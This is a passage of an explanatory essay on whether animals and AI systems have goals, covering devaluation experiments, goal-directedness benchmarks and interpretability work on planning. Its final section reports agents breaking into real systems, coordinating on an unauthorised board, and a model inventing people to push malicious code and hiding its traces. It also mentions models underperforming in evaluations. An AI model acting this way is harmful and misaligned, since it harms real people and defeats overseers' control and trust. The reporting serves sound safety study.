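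2. The rats ate pellets and received injections of lithium chloride, which makes rats ill. In one group the illness followed the pellets. In the other, pellets and illness came at separate times.
3. The rats could press the lever again, but it no longer delivered pellets.

The rats that fell ill after eating came to eat fewer pellets than the others, and in the final stage they also pressed the lever less. They seem to have combined two things they learned separately, that pressing produces pellets and that the pellets are disgusting. Illness alone can't explain the difference, because both groups had the same injections. The rats also couldn't have learned during the test that pressing now led to something nasty, because no pellets arrived.

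Robert Rescorla's later experiments make it unlikely that the sick rats were just less active. His rats pressed a lever for one food and pulled a chain for another. After he paired one of the foods with illness, they cut back on the action that had earned it. *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice* describes a gentler method. Before the test, mice spent 45 minutes drinking either the flavour they had earned by pressing or a different one. Those with limited training pressed less after drinking the flavour they had earned, although they had drunk the same amount both times.

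Adams also found that long training removes the effect. *Model-based decision making and model-free learning* (Drummond and Niv, 2024) gives 4 daily sessions as typical short training and 15 as long training. After long training, rats keep pressing for pellets they would now refuse to eat. The two kinds of control depend partly on different brain areas. Damage to one part of the striatum, a structure deep in the brain, makes rats with long training sensitive to devaluation again. Damage to part of the prefrontal cortex makes rats with moderate training insensitive to it.

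Repetition alone doesn't explain why actions become habits. In *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, Bouton (2021) reports that rats whose lever worked only during a 30-second tone were still goal-directed after 66 sessions and about 1,054 rewards. When the lever always works, about 360 rewards can be enough to create a habit. Only about half of the tones brought these rats any food. When every tone did, rats formed a habit. Bouton suggests that animals stop paying attention to what they are doing once the reward becomes predictable.

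Some rats that appear to fail a devaluation test may simply not have learned yet that the result has become worse. Balleine and colleagues trained 16 thirsty rats to perform two actions in order, such as pulling a chain and then pressing a lever, for a sugar solution. Half received the injection that made them ill straight after a session with the sugar, and the other half six hours later, too late for them to associate the illness with the sugar. In the next day's test, the rats injected straight away performed the second action less than the others did, but the first action just as often. That looks like a habit followed within seconds by a goal-directed action. But in another experiment, rats that tasted the sugar again after their illness also cut back on the first action.

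### Two programs and a spoiled reward

In 2005 Daw, Niv and Dayan explained the difference between habits and goals using two kinds of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. Their paper, *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, reduces the rat's task to two steps. Pressing the lever delivers food to a tray, and going to the tray then gives a reward of 1. Any other sequence gives no reward.

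A stored-value program keeps one number for each action in each situation, an estimate of the total reward that will follow. After every action it corrects the number:

$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\left[R+\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\right].$$

Here $Q(s,a)$ is the stored value of action $a$ in situation $s$, $R$ is the immediate reward, $s'$ is the next situation, and $\alpha$ sets the size of the correction. The expression in brackets is the difference between the program's new estimate and its previous one.

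A planning program instead stores what each action leads to and how much each result is worth. It chooses by working forward from the lever to the food and looking up what the food is worth. The table shows both programs with $\alpha=0.5$, assuming the planner needs to observe each step only once.

| Stage | Stored value of collecting food | Stored value of pressing | Planner's value of pressing |
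|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After 1 trial | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| After 2 trials | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1 |
| After long training | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Food spoiled, away from the lever | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After 1 trial with spoiled food | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| After 2 trials with spoiled food | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 |

When the food loses its value, the planner changes one entry, the worth of the food, and its next calculation gives pressing a value of 0. The stored-value program has no such entry. Its value of 1 for pressing summarises past rewards without recording that they were food, so the food's loss of value doesn't change it directly. The program has to press, collect the spoiled food and correct its values step by step, and the value of pressing doesn't begin to fall until the second trial. In a real devaluation test, no food arrives, so the program couldn't learn this way. Its pressing would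 fade as the rewards stopped, but no faster than if the food were still good.

Daw and colleagues propose that the brain has both a planning system and a system that uses stored values, and follows whichever is more certain. Planning makes good use of a little experience, but each extra step ahead adds error. Stored values need a lot of experience, but are then quick and reliable to use. This would explain why long training produces habits, and why an action further from the food becomes a habit sooner.

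A stored-value program could still pass a badly designed test. If a red light had always come on during training when the food was bad, the program would have learned a low value for pressing under a red light. It would then stop pressing as soon as the light came on, without representing food at all. The food's loss of value therefore has to be new to the system.

The planning program passes the test even when the loss is new. It is goal-directed because it plans from what its actions lead to, and it is a machine in every ordinary sense of the word. It has never processed human writing, so it can't be imitating people. But a programmer set the value of food at 1, so passing doesn't show that the program has a purpose of its own.

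### Butlin's test of how a system learned

The philosopher Patrick Butlin thinks that stored-value programs have goals too. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), he argues that a system is an agent if it has learned to produce outputs because of what they make possible later. He compares two neural networks, AlexNet and DQN. AlexNet learned to label pictures from examples with the correct answers attached. Its label for one picture did not affect which picture came next, so looking ahead could not have improved its results. DQN learned to play Atari games from the screen and the score. When a move earned no points but led to a place where points were available, a rule like the one above passed credit back to that move.

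By this standard, a rat with a habit still has a goal, because it acquired the habit by getting food for pressing. Butlin says he is not trying to capture the psychologists' contrast between habit and goal-directed behaviour. Conversely, a program that plans with a map its programmer supplied would pass a devaluation test, but Butlin wouldn't call it an agent, because it learned nothing.

His account depends on a system's history, which its behaviour doesn't always reveal. If engineers trained a second network to copy DQN's moves from a list of correct answers, it might play identically. Butlin denies that the copy is an agent, because its training rewarded matching the list regardless of where the moves led. His account is a reasonable way to explain why the moves exist, but it is less useful for predicting what the copy will do next, which is what most people want to know when they ask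 whether an AI agent has a goal.

Butlin also denied in 2022 that language models trained only to predict text are agents. During that training, a model's guess at one word doesn't change the text it sees next. In later stages, developers may reward a model for a finished answer or a repaired program. The model's earlier words and actions then affect what it has to work with afterwards, and training gives them some of the credit for the result. A model trained this way seems to meet Butlin's condition, at least for the behaviour the rewards produced.

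### Devaluing a result for a language model

A devaluation test for an AI agent would be easy to run but hard to interpret. Suppose an agent is converting files for a client and stops when its user writes that the client no longer wants them. The agent may only be following an instruction. Human writing also contains many stories of people who abandon an errand once it becomes pointless, so a model could stop because that is how such stories usually continue.

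The rat experiments suggest some controls. Researchers could give the agent two tools with meaningless names and let it discover that one produces files for client A and the other for client B. Later, the agent would read in an unrelated document that client A had closed. Nobody would mention the tools or tell it to stop. If it then used only B's tool, it would have combined two new facts, as the rats did, and could not have taken the answer from a familiar story. If it went on using both, the researchers would need to ask it whether client A still wanted files. A "yes" might mean only that it had missed the news, whereas an agent that answered "no" and kept producing the files would resemble the rat that presses for pellets it won't eat.

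An agent might pass even this test by working out what a sensible assistant would do and then doing it. It would still be goal-directed, even if it had learned to be so from human examples, because to work that out in a new situation it would have to represent the result and how its actions would lead to it.

### Whether models use all their ability

Most tests of goals in language models measure something other than devaluation. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, asked how fully models use their abilities on a task someone has given them. Success alone can't answer this, because a weak model may be doing its best and a strong one may be coasting. They therefore compared each model with what it could have achieved:

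$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{R_{\text{actual}}-R_{\text{random}}}{R_{\text{full}}-R_{\text{random}}}.$$

The three terms are average scores for the model, for random choices, and for a model that fully used the same abilities. If the model built a tower 17 cm high, random choices produced one of 15 cm, and full use of the model's abilities produced one of 18 cm, the model's goal-directedness would be 2/3.

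The tasks used three, four or five simulated blocks. In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks without being told their heights. It could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement contained a random error of about 10%. A single measurement of an 8 cm block is typically off by 0.8 cm, while the average of 16 is typically off by 0.2 cm. The researchers also tested separately how well each model could estimate the height of one block, then simulated the towers it would have built with equally good estimates. Other tasks involved dividing the blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with interruptions. In the versions with interruptions, one action in five went wrong at random, and irrelevant extracts from Wikipedia sometimes appeared.

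Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs on each task. Most fell short of a full score of 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and on the tasks that required measuring, their shortfall was small enough that it could have been chance. Every model measured each block fewer times when measuring was only the first step of a larger task, and longer contexts didn't explain the decline. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, then built poorly matched towers without taking any more.

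The models ranked in roughly the same order on each task, which suggests that the score reflects something fairly stable about each model. Encouragement made a small difference. Gemini 2.0 Flash did better when its instructions included "really go for it" and worse when they said that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it didn't come close to using its full abilities.

A high score shows that a model used its abilities towards the result it was given, but not how it did so. A short program that measured every block fifty times and stacked the two tallest would also score about 1, and it would do the same if nobody wanted a tower any more. Imitation is a limited worry here. The heights were random, so a model couldn't copy the answer from its training data, and sounding diligent wouldn't make the tower taller. Persistence is easier to misread. In another test, a tower of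 15 blocks kept falling down, and the researchers recorded how far the models rebuilt it. Rebuilding may show commitment to the goal, but language models can also get stuck repeating the same output. Everitt and colleagues note this problem with their count of repeated measurements, which can't distinguish habitual from deliberate behaviour.

A low score is just as ambiguous, because a model that stopped measuring early might have had a competing goal rather than none. Developers may have trained the models to keep answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block sixteen times. Everitt and colleagues compare this to animals, which always balance the task at hand against saving energy. The results are also old by the standards of the field. The researchers couldn't systematically test the reasoning models of the time, because these often made up the simulation's replies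 instead of waiting for them.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines behavioural tests with evidence from inside the model. It warns that good behaviour becomes weaker evidence of good objectives as models become more capable, since a system may behave helpfully to serve other objectives. It also cites research on models that deliberately do badly in evaluations. Such a model could also distort Everitt's measure. If it underperformed when estimating a single block, the researchers would underestimate its ability, and its score on the larger task would be too high, perhaps even above 1.

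### Trading points against pain

Rats weigh food against effort and illness. Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, tested language models for similar trade-offs in a simple game. A model had to score as many points as possible by choosing 1, 2 or 3, and 3 scored the most. In some versions, the researchers told the model that choosing 3 would also cause it a brief pain of a given intensity. In others, they told it that choosing 2 would give it pleasure.

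Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Command R+, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each made at least one clear trade-off, where most of their answers favoured points until the pain or pleasure reached some intensity, and then favoured avoiding the pain or getting the pleasure. Llama 3.1 405B showed some gradual sensitivity. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain but tended to prefer points to pleasure, whatever the intensity.

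A switch shows that the stated intensity affected the choice, as it would if the model were weighing the pain against the points. But as far as anyone can tell, nothing painful happened to any model. The rats had been ill, whereas the models had only read a sentence. People often write that a little discomfort is worth a prize and that agony isn't, so a model that had learned this pattern would switch at a plausible point even with nothing at stake. Failures to switch are just as hard to interpret, since always avoiding pain is a consistent policy. A model might follow it because its developers had trained it to treat any mention of harm with caution.

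One control is to remove the familiar words. *Beyond Mimicry* (2025) extends the game to rewards and penalties that don't mention pain or pleasure. A stricter control would give the penalty an invented name and let the model discover its effect by losing something it needed later in the game, such as a tool. The model couldn't have learned an attitude to the name from human writing, so if it came to avoid the penalty, it would have to be responding to the penalty's effects.

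Even in the original game, according to the summary in *Beyond Mimicry*, GPT-4o traded points against pain when the instructions gave the pain's intensity as a number, but not when they described it in words. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in both cases. GPT-4o's inconsistency would be surprising if it had a stable aversion to pain.

### Whether consistent preferences are enough

Mazeika and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied preferences that nobody had set for the model in the instructions. They had models choose between many pairs of possible outcomes and checked whether one scale of value could account for all the choices. Someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice, and juice to tea can't be following any single scale. As *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) explains, the method uses a model named after the psychologist Louis Thurstone, which allows for some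 inconsistency. In its standard form, each outcome $x$ has an average value $\mu_x$ and a variance $\sigma_x^2$, and

$$P(x\text{ chosen over }y)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative probability of the bell curve. If $x$ is worth 1 and $y$ is worth 0, each with a variance of 0.5, the fraction is 1 and $x$ should win about 84% of the time.

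Mazeika and colleagues found that this kind of scale fitted larger models' choices better than smaller models'. They favour the view that language models have coherent values that shape their decisions, rather than merely repeating opinions. *How AI Systems Think About Education* has since used the same method to study models' preferences about education.

A good fit is evidence against random answers, but much weaker evidence against imitation. Human writing contains many widely shared preferences, such as saving a life over saving a painting. A model that predicted how a typical thoughtful person would answer would also give consistent answers, and they would become more consistent as its predictions improved. We would therefore expect larger models to be more coherent even if they were only imitating people.

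Critics also object that such preferences shift with the wording of the question, an argument List reports about language models' beliefs and desires in general. A scale may fit a model's choices very well when every question uses the same wording, but fail when someone swaps the order of the options or adds "no preference". The scale would then describe only how the model responds to a particular questionnaire. Sensitivity to small changes in wording doesn't rule out preferences, because people's choices shift too, and nobody concludes that they don't care about the outcome. In a 1981 experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, most people chose a programme that would save 200 of 600 lives for certain, but most rejected the same programme when the description said that 400 people would die.

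It therefore matters how much the choices change and what changes them. Researchers could fit the scale using one wording and test its predictions on others, with the options in random order. They could also give the model a task in which it must give up a higher score to get the outcome it chose in the questionnaire, without reminding it of its earlier answers. If it still chose that outcome, the preference would be affecting its behaviour outside the questionnaire. If it didn't, the preference probably affected only its answers to the questionnaire.

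### Whether any failure shows that AI cannot have goals

None of these experiments supports a general claim that AI can't have goals. A failure is evidence about one system on one task, and the cause may be a competing goal, a missed piece of information or a long-practised routine. Rats with long training fail the devaluation test, and psychologists conclude that these rats are pressing the lever out of habit, not that rats can't have goals.

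On its own, the stored-value program cannot respond to a new devaluation without fresh experience, because it doesn't record which result its values came from. Further training by the same rule wouldn't change that. But this argument applies only to that design, and a programmer who adds a record of results gets a planning program, which adjusts at once.

The tests provide less evidence about whether a system has purposes of its own. Experimenters chose the towers and the points, so even a perfect performance would show only how well a model pursues someone else's goal. Mazeika's method comes closer to testing for a system's own purposes because nobody told the models which outcomes to prefer, although their preferences still came from training that people had designed.

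## Experiments on goals and plans inside neural networks

Suppose an agent in a maze turns left when the quickest way out is to the right. It may not be trying to get out, or it may be trying but wrong about where the exit is. An observer can't always tell which from its behavior alone. A correct turn is ambiguous too, because either a habit or a plan could produce it. But researchers can record every number an artificial neural network computes, and nobody can make a comparably complete recording of a rat's brain.

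*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* uses such recordings to study mistakes. The researchers had GPT-OSS-20B, a language model with published weights, move one square at a time through grids drawn in text. They used its internal activity to reconstruct a rough map of where it represented itself and the goal. On average, 58% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the reconstructed one. Some of these matches must be luck, because only four moves are possible. Still, a purely behavioural test would have counted all of these moves as failures to pursue the goal.

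### Reading a network's activity and changing it

The numbers that a network computes while processing an input are its activations. A probe is a small, separate model that researchers train to read some quantity from them. A linear probe computes

$$\hat p=\mathrm{softmax}(Wh+b),$$

where $h$ is the list of activations at one place in the network, and $W$ and $b$ are numbers that the researchers fit to examples. The softmax function turns the results into a probability for each possible answer, such as each square where the goal might be. If the probe also does well on new examples, the activations contain the information.

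A probe may find information in a network that the network doesn't use. For example, a tiny network that turns toward a piece of cheese might store the cheese's side (+1 for right, −1 for left) in two numbers, $h_1$ and $h_2$, with only $h_1$ affecting the turn. A probe can read the side perfectly from either number, so finding out which one matters requires changing them. Reversing the sign of $h_1$ reverses the turn, while reversing the sign of $h_2$ has no effect.

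In a real network, researchers can replace some activations with those from a different input, which they call patching. They can also steer the network by adding a chosen vector $v$ at some strength $\alpha$:

$$h'=h+\alpha v.$$

A large enough disturbance will change almost any network's output, so careful studies also try random vectors of the same size.

A failed edit is harder to interpret. Suppose the tiny network stored the cheese's side in three numbers, each $1$ for right or $-1$ for left, and turned right if their sum was positive and left if it was negative. With the cheese on the right, reversing the sign of one number would give $1+1-1=1$, so the network would still turn right even though it uses all three.

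### A maze network with an editable destination

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that other researchers had trained to find cheese in mazes. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top-right corner. When the cheese could be anywhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes to the corner. Predictions based on three distances, including how far the cheese was from the corner, were right in 82% of mazes, compared with 71% for always guessing "cheese".

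About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 grids, each laid out roughly like the maze. In eleven of them, the researchers found high values wherever the cheese was. They replaced these eleven grids with the ones the network produced for another maze. If the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the network's preferred move at a fork changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% if the cheese was in the same place.

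They then set just one of the 32,768 activations to a high value. The network often walked to the corresponding part of the maze instead of to the cheese. Steering it to places far from its usual route to the corner was harder. Editing all eleven grids worked slightly better than editing one, and moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network must have had other ways of tracking the cheese.

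This network therefore represents where the cheese is, and that representation helps determine where the network goes. Goal-directedness also requires a representation of how actions lead to a result, such as reaching the cheese, which these experiments didn't look for. The network also sometimes didn't head for the location it represented, whether or not anyone had edited that representation.

### A Sokoban network that plans

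In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets, and one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game from rewards, without being given a model of how the game works or a procedure for searching through possible moves. They would count it as planning if it formed plans, evaluated them by predicting their consequences, and acted on them.

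Researchers studied a network that plays a box-pushing game. They trained probes to predict, for each square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. The probes did much better with the network's activations than with the board, so they weren't simply working out the answers from the position. Drawn as arrows, the predictions formed routes from boxes to targets, which grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some levels, the network first marked an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one.

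To test whether the network acted on these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to the network's activations for squares on the short route, and a vector for moving along the long route to those at its start. An edit counted as successful only if the network then solved the level by the long route.

| Edit | Success with probe vectors | Success with random vectors |
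|---|---|---|
| Send the player the long way | 90–99% | 28–34% |
| Push a box the long way | 56–81% | 4–32% |

The ranges cover the network's three layers. In the examples the researchers illustrate, the edit also changed the network's plan for squares they had not edited.

The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, since it comes mainly from examples that the researchers judged by eye. But the network clearly forms and follows plans, even though no programmer wrote a planner. The stored-value program in the rat example also had no planner, and it couldn't respond to spoiled food without fresh experience. The Sokoban network shows that a system that learns from rewards without a built-in planner needn't have that limitation. Bush and colleagues also report evidence of planning in a network without recurrent connections, so planning may not require recurrence.

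### Choosing a rhyme before writing the line

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes a rhyming couplet, it often picks out possible rhyming words before starting the second line, rather than improvising until the last word. Given a first line about a man who saw a carrot and had to grab it, the model wrote a second line comparing his hunger to a starving rabbit. To trace how it did this, the researchers built an approximate copy of the model out of "features", many of which respond to a recognisable idea. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line.

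The researchers then suppressed "rabbit" inside Claude, and it wrote about a powerful habit instead, without the comparison that had led up to the rabbit. In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected "rabbit" or "green" as the planned word, and the line ended with that word in 70% of cases. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Claude may not always plan, or the method may miss some of its plans.

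In *What's the Plan?* (2026), Maar, Paperno and colleagues tested 23 open models with a simpler method. They averaged a model's activations at the end of lines that rhyme with "pain", subtracted the average for lines that rhyme with "sick", and added the difference to the activations at the end of a new poem's first line. The rhyme usually changed as intended. This result alone is weak evidence of planning, because editing those activations is much like swapping the word the model has just read.

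The words before the rhyme are better evidence of planning. The researchers took second lines that a model had written, removed the first line and the final word, and asked the model to fill the gap. Every model chose words with the original rhyme more often than chance, so the earlier words in the line already made that rhyme more likely. In a similar experiment with questions, steering a model toward an answer like "heart" instead of "eye" made it write "a" more often and "an" less often before the noun.

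*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) found that such planning grows with model size, but that even large models seldom plan far ahead.

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) reports that probes could detect the coming rhyme in activations at the line break in the largest models of three families. The researchers then replaced those activations with ones from a poem with a different rhyme. In Gemma-3-27B, up to 63% of lines took the other rhyme, but in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, almost none did. The same edit at the last word of the first line worked well in every layer of those two models, so they were still getting the rhyme from that word. The information at the line break had little effect on what they wrote, even though probes could detect it.

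### Agents that act over many steps

A rhyme is due about eight tokens after the line break, but an agent may have to pursue a result through dozens of actions. *Represented but Not Used* (Luo, Pan and colleagues, November 2026) studied three open models on two tasks. In one, the agent had to cross a five-by-five grid within 24 moves, seeing only the neighbouring squares and remembering those it had already seen. In the other, it had to buy a suitable product from a simulated online shop.

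The researchers asked whether the models represented how good each available action was. On the grid, they rated a move higher if it left a shorter route to the goal on the part of the map the agent had seen. In the shop, they estimated the value of clicking a product by letting the model continue from there 40 times and averaging its final scores.

Linear probes usually identified the better action, even when the agent had to make a detour that made the straight-line direction misleading, but the agents often took a worse one. On the grid, the probe was right and the agent wrong in 34% to 58% of decisions, depending on the model, while the reverse happened in less than 2%. In the shop, the probe was right and the agent wrong in 40% to 44% of decisions, and the reverse happened in 8% to 13%.

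Pushing the activations along the probe's own direction had little consistent effect on what the agents chose. Luo and colleagues therefore derived a different edit from how the activations change when the actions' values differ. This edit shifted choices more reliably, mainly in later layers. When they used it throughout a task to favour the action the probe scored highest, the smallest model's success rate on 100 new grids rose from 14% to 30%, and the largest model's from 59% to 68%.

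After these results, it is hard to deny that the agents contain some information about where their actions lead. But a goal-directed agent uses such information to choose, and these agents often seem not to have done so. In those cases, they resembled the rats that kept pressing for food they would refuse to eat. Alternatively, the probe, which learned from the correct answers, may have combined pieces of information that the model itself never put together.

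Some agents also reason in writing before each move, so the text may contain part of their plan. *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied GPT-OSS-20B on a grid where it had to fetch a key to open a door. The researchers took part of the model's reasoning from one decision and pasted it into its reasoning for another, where it had chosen a different move. When they made the model choose immediately, it gave the move from the pasted reasoning a probability of 60% to 67%, and its original move in that situation only 13% to 17%.

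Edits to the activations had much less effect. Steering the model toward a particular move succeeded in 3.6% of cases, the same as with a random vector. Replacing all the activations over the last twelve tokens of reasoning succeeded in at most 21%. Okcu and colleagues warn that this doesn't show that the model doesn't use the information in those activations, since other edits might have worked. The results suggest that the written reasoning is part of how this agent chooses, and not just a report of a choice already made. Researchers can therefore intervene on such an agent in some ways just by changing its text.

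These experiments used small models and short tasks, while commercial agents can work on software for hours. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) points out that most of the successful explanations of what happens inside networks come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs. In an agent, the relevant computation may be spread over many steps.

### Whether these networks only react or only predict

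People who say that an AI system only reacts usually mean that it responds to its present input without representing any future result. The Sokoban network is a clear counterexample, because its plans became more accurate when researchers kept the player still for five moves, even though nothing on the board had changed. The maze network is a weaker counterexample, because it turns each picture of the maze directly into a move. But it uses a stored location to produce that move, and researchers could redirect the network by changing the location while keeping the picture the same.

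Concluding that a language model can't plan because it only predicts the next word would be the redescription fallacy. When Claude wrote the word "like" in its line about the carrot, it did so partly because it was planning to end the line with "rabbit".

Maar and colleagues take a more careful argument against planning in language models from the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati and his co-authors. The argument is that a model can't be reasoning in a principled way on its own, because it takes the same amount of time on every token, however hard the problem. This is a good reason to doubt that a single pass could solve an arbitrarily long planning problem. But a couplet needs only a short plan, and a model that writes out its reasoning can use thousands of passes.

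### Whose goal it is and how long it lasts

A model may represent a goal without having it. In the grid experiments, the instructions named the goal and the grid marked it with a letter, so a probe that finds the goal may show only that the model contains information from its input. Successful edits are better evidence, but they don't fully answer the objection. Editing a model's representation of what a bank robber wants would change the story it was writing, even though the goal belongs to the robber and not the model.

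A better experiment would give an agent one goal and have it write about a character with the opposite goal. If researchers could edit a representation in the network and change how the agent used its tools without changing how it wrote the character, they would have good reason to think the representation was of the agent's own goal. The problem of telling the two goals apart doesn't arise for the maze and Sokoban networks, because they don't write about characters.

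A goal that guides the agent may still come from its instructions. GPT-OSS-20B also tended to move toward a useless key in its grid, which nobody had asked it to do. It picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three-quarters of its mistaken moves took it closer to the key. The researchers suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. That association might explain the tendency, but having a purpose of its own would require more than such an association.

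The plans that researchers have found in language models are also short-lived. Claude's plan for a rhyme lasts only until the end of the line. In GPT-OSS-20B, a probe predicted the agent's next move correctly 66% of the time but all of its next five moves only 7% of the time, which is still far better than the 0.1% expected from guessing.

*Goal-Drift Probes* looks at something longer-lasting, the kind of household task an agent is working on. Its probes could identify this with 83% accuracy, and could predict failure three steps ahead. Because the probes only read the network's activity, these results don't show that the activity kept the agent on its task. Behavioural evidence suggests that how well an agent keeps to its goal can depend heavily on its context. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent models had to maximise profits in a simulated hedge fund. They kept to this goal under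 pressure, but often drifted from it when their context contained the record of a weaker agent that had done so.

Even a lasting representation that guided behaviour might not be a desire, because philosophers disagree about what a desire is. Some think wanting something is being disposed to do what one believes will bring it about. On that view, the Sokoban network's plans are important evidence, though a critic could still ask whether it has beliefs. Others think wanting something involves being disposed to feel pleased when it happens, and none of these experiments tests for that. A third group connects desire with the way rewards drive learning. The Sokoban network learned from rewards but stops learning once its weights are frozen, so someone with this view would have to decide whether past learning is enough.

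### What researchers have found and what they can't measure this way

Sceptics have named several properties that they think AI systems lack. The table shows what experiments inside networks have found so far.

| Property | Evidence |
|---|---|
| A representation of a result that guides behaviour | found in the maze and Sokoban networks, and for rhymes in language models |
| A plan linking actions to a result | found in the Sokoban network; weaker evidence in language-model agents |
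| Revising a plan | found in the Sokoban network, judged partly by eye |
| Planning far ahead within the network | looked for in language models and seldom found |
| Action values that reliably decide the choice | looked for in three small agents and not found |
| A representation that keeps an agent on a long task | probes can read the task, but it is unclear whether the agent uses that signal |

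These methods can't detect some other properties. A probe can't detect experience unless researchers already know which activations go with it. Activations can't show whether a system maintains itself, because that depends on who repairs the computer and pays for the electricity. They also can't show where a goal came from, because an exact copy of a network would give the same readings and respond to the same edits, whatever its history.

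## Reports of what AI agents have done, and surveys of how people interpret them

The experiments that looked inside networks used small models on grids, couplets and short shopping trips. In July 2026, two tests of much more capable agents went wrong, and the reports describe the agents working toward a result over many steps, sometimes for days. Nearly all of this evidence consists of what the agents did, what they wrote while doing it, and how models answered questions afterwards.

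### Two tests that reached real targets

OpenAI was measuring how well its agents could find and exploit security flaws when some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' AI models. METR (2026), which evaluates AI models, reports that the hack lasted several days and that the agents coordinated it on an unauthorised message board. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents also got into a Modal Labs customer's systems and a user's account at another service.

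Cheung's *Anthropomorphize AI, but first learn what ‘AI wants’ means* summarises what investigators from METR and Redwood Research found. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on a set of security problems. The people who wrote the problems estimated that 30% to 40% were impossible by mistake. Training had made the agents very persistent, so those with impossible problems looked for ways to cheat. One of them found that it could leave messages where other agents would find them, and asked for help this way. Its request started the shared message board, which about 1,200 agents eventually joined.

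The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines new models, ran the other test. Its agents had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI gave them access to the real internet and switched off the developers' filters against misuse, to see the most the models could do. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, in 10 of 122 runs. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions.

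In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. Nobody had told it to deceive anyone, but it invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged the code in public, the model edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

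Cheung quotes the mathematician Timothy Gowers, who uses an AI system's "wants" to mean only "outward behaviour that it is reasonable to think of as fulfilling aims". Gowers thinks that the Hugging Face incident and others like it show beyond reasonable doubt that AI systems have wants in this sense. He is claiming only that the agents were outcome-directed, which is hard to dispute.

Some evidence also suggests that the agents were goal-directed. They wrote about what an action would lead to before they took it, and the experiments with pasted reasoning suggest that such writing can be part of how an agent chooses. But the agents were pursuing a result the testers had set, so neither incident shows an agent with a purpose of its own.

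### Telling the model that its target was real

During the incident, Mythos 5 called the people it was attacking "personas". It may therefore have the excuse that it thought they were characters in the exercise. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident in a simulator without internet access.

Agents on long tasks fill up their context, so the surrounding program sometimes replaces the full record with a summary. The researchers took the record at the point where Mythos 5 was about to submit the malicious code and generated the usual summary. They removed misleading words such as "persona" and added as many as 16 clarifications, which stated or implied that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they either let the model continue or asked it directly about the maintainer.

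Once about four of the 16 clarifications were in place, Mythos 5 said more often than not that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test. With all 16 in place, it still continued the attack in all 25 runs.

When the researchers also added a section to the summary saying "DO NOT ATTACK", the model continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

Several other models showed a milder gap between answers and behaviour, but the number depends on the question they were asked. All seven models in the researchers' main comparison consistently said yes when asked whether an attack would harm a real person, yet six of them often attacked in separate runs where they continued the task from the same kind of summary. When the question was only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models, all Anthropic's.

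Part of the gap between Mythos 5's judgements and its actions can be explained without concluding that it has no coherent goals. "This would harm someone" is a judgement of fact, and a burglar can make it sincerely and still commit the burglary. The model might have had one stable goal, finishing the challenge, and given little weight to strangers. The effect of the direct order fits this explanation. But Mythos 5 also said, when asked, that the attack was outside the scope of its task, which fits less well. It apparently had the information that it was exceeding its instructions but didn't use it until someone wrote the prohibition in capitals.

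The way Mythos 5 argued is more damaging. Järviniemi and colleagues collected 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, all of which favoured the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 gave more of these arguments than any other model in the comparison. For example, it inferred that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers keep such a file. It also argued that a responsible exercise would never require an attack on a stranger, which assumes that the exercise required the attack. Sometimes it took the 2026 date as a sign that the whole environment was fake.

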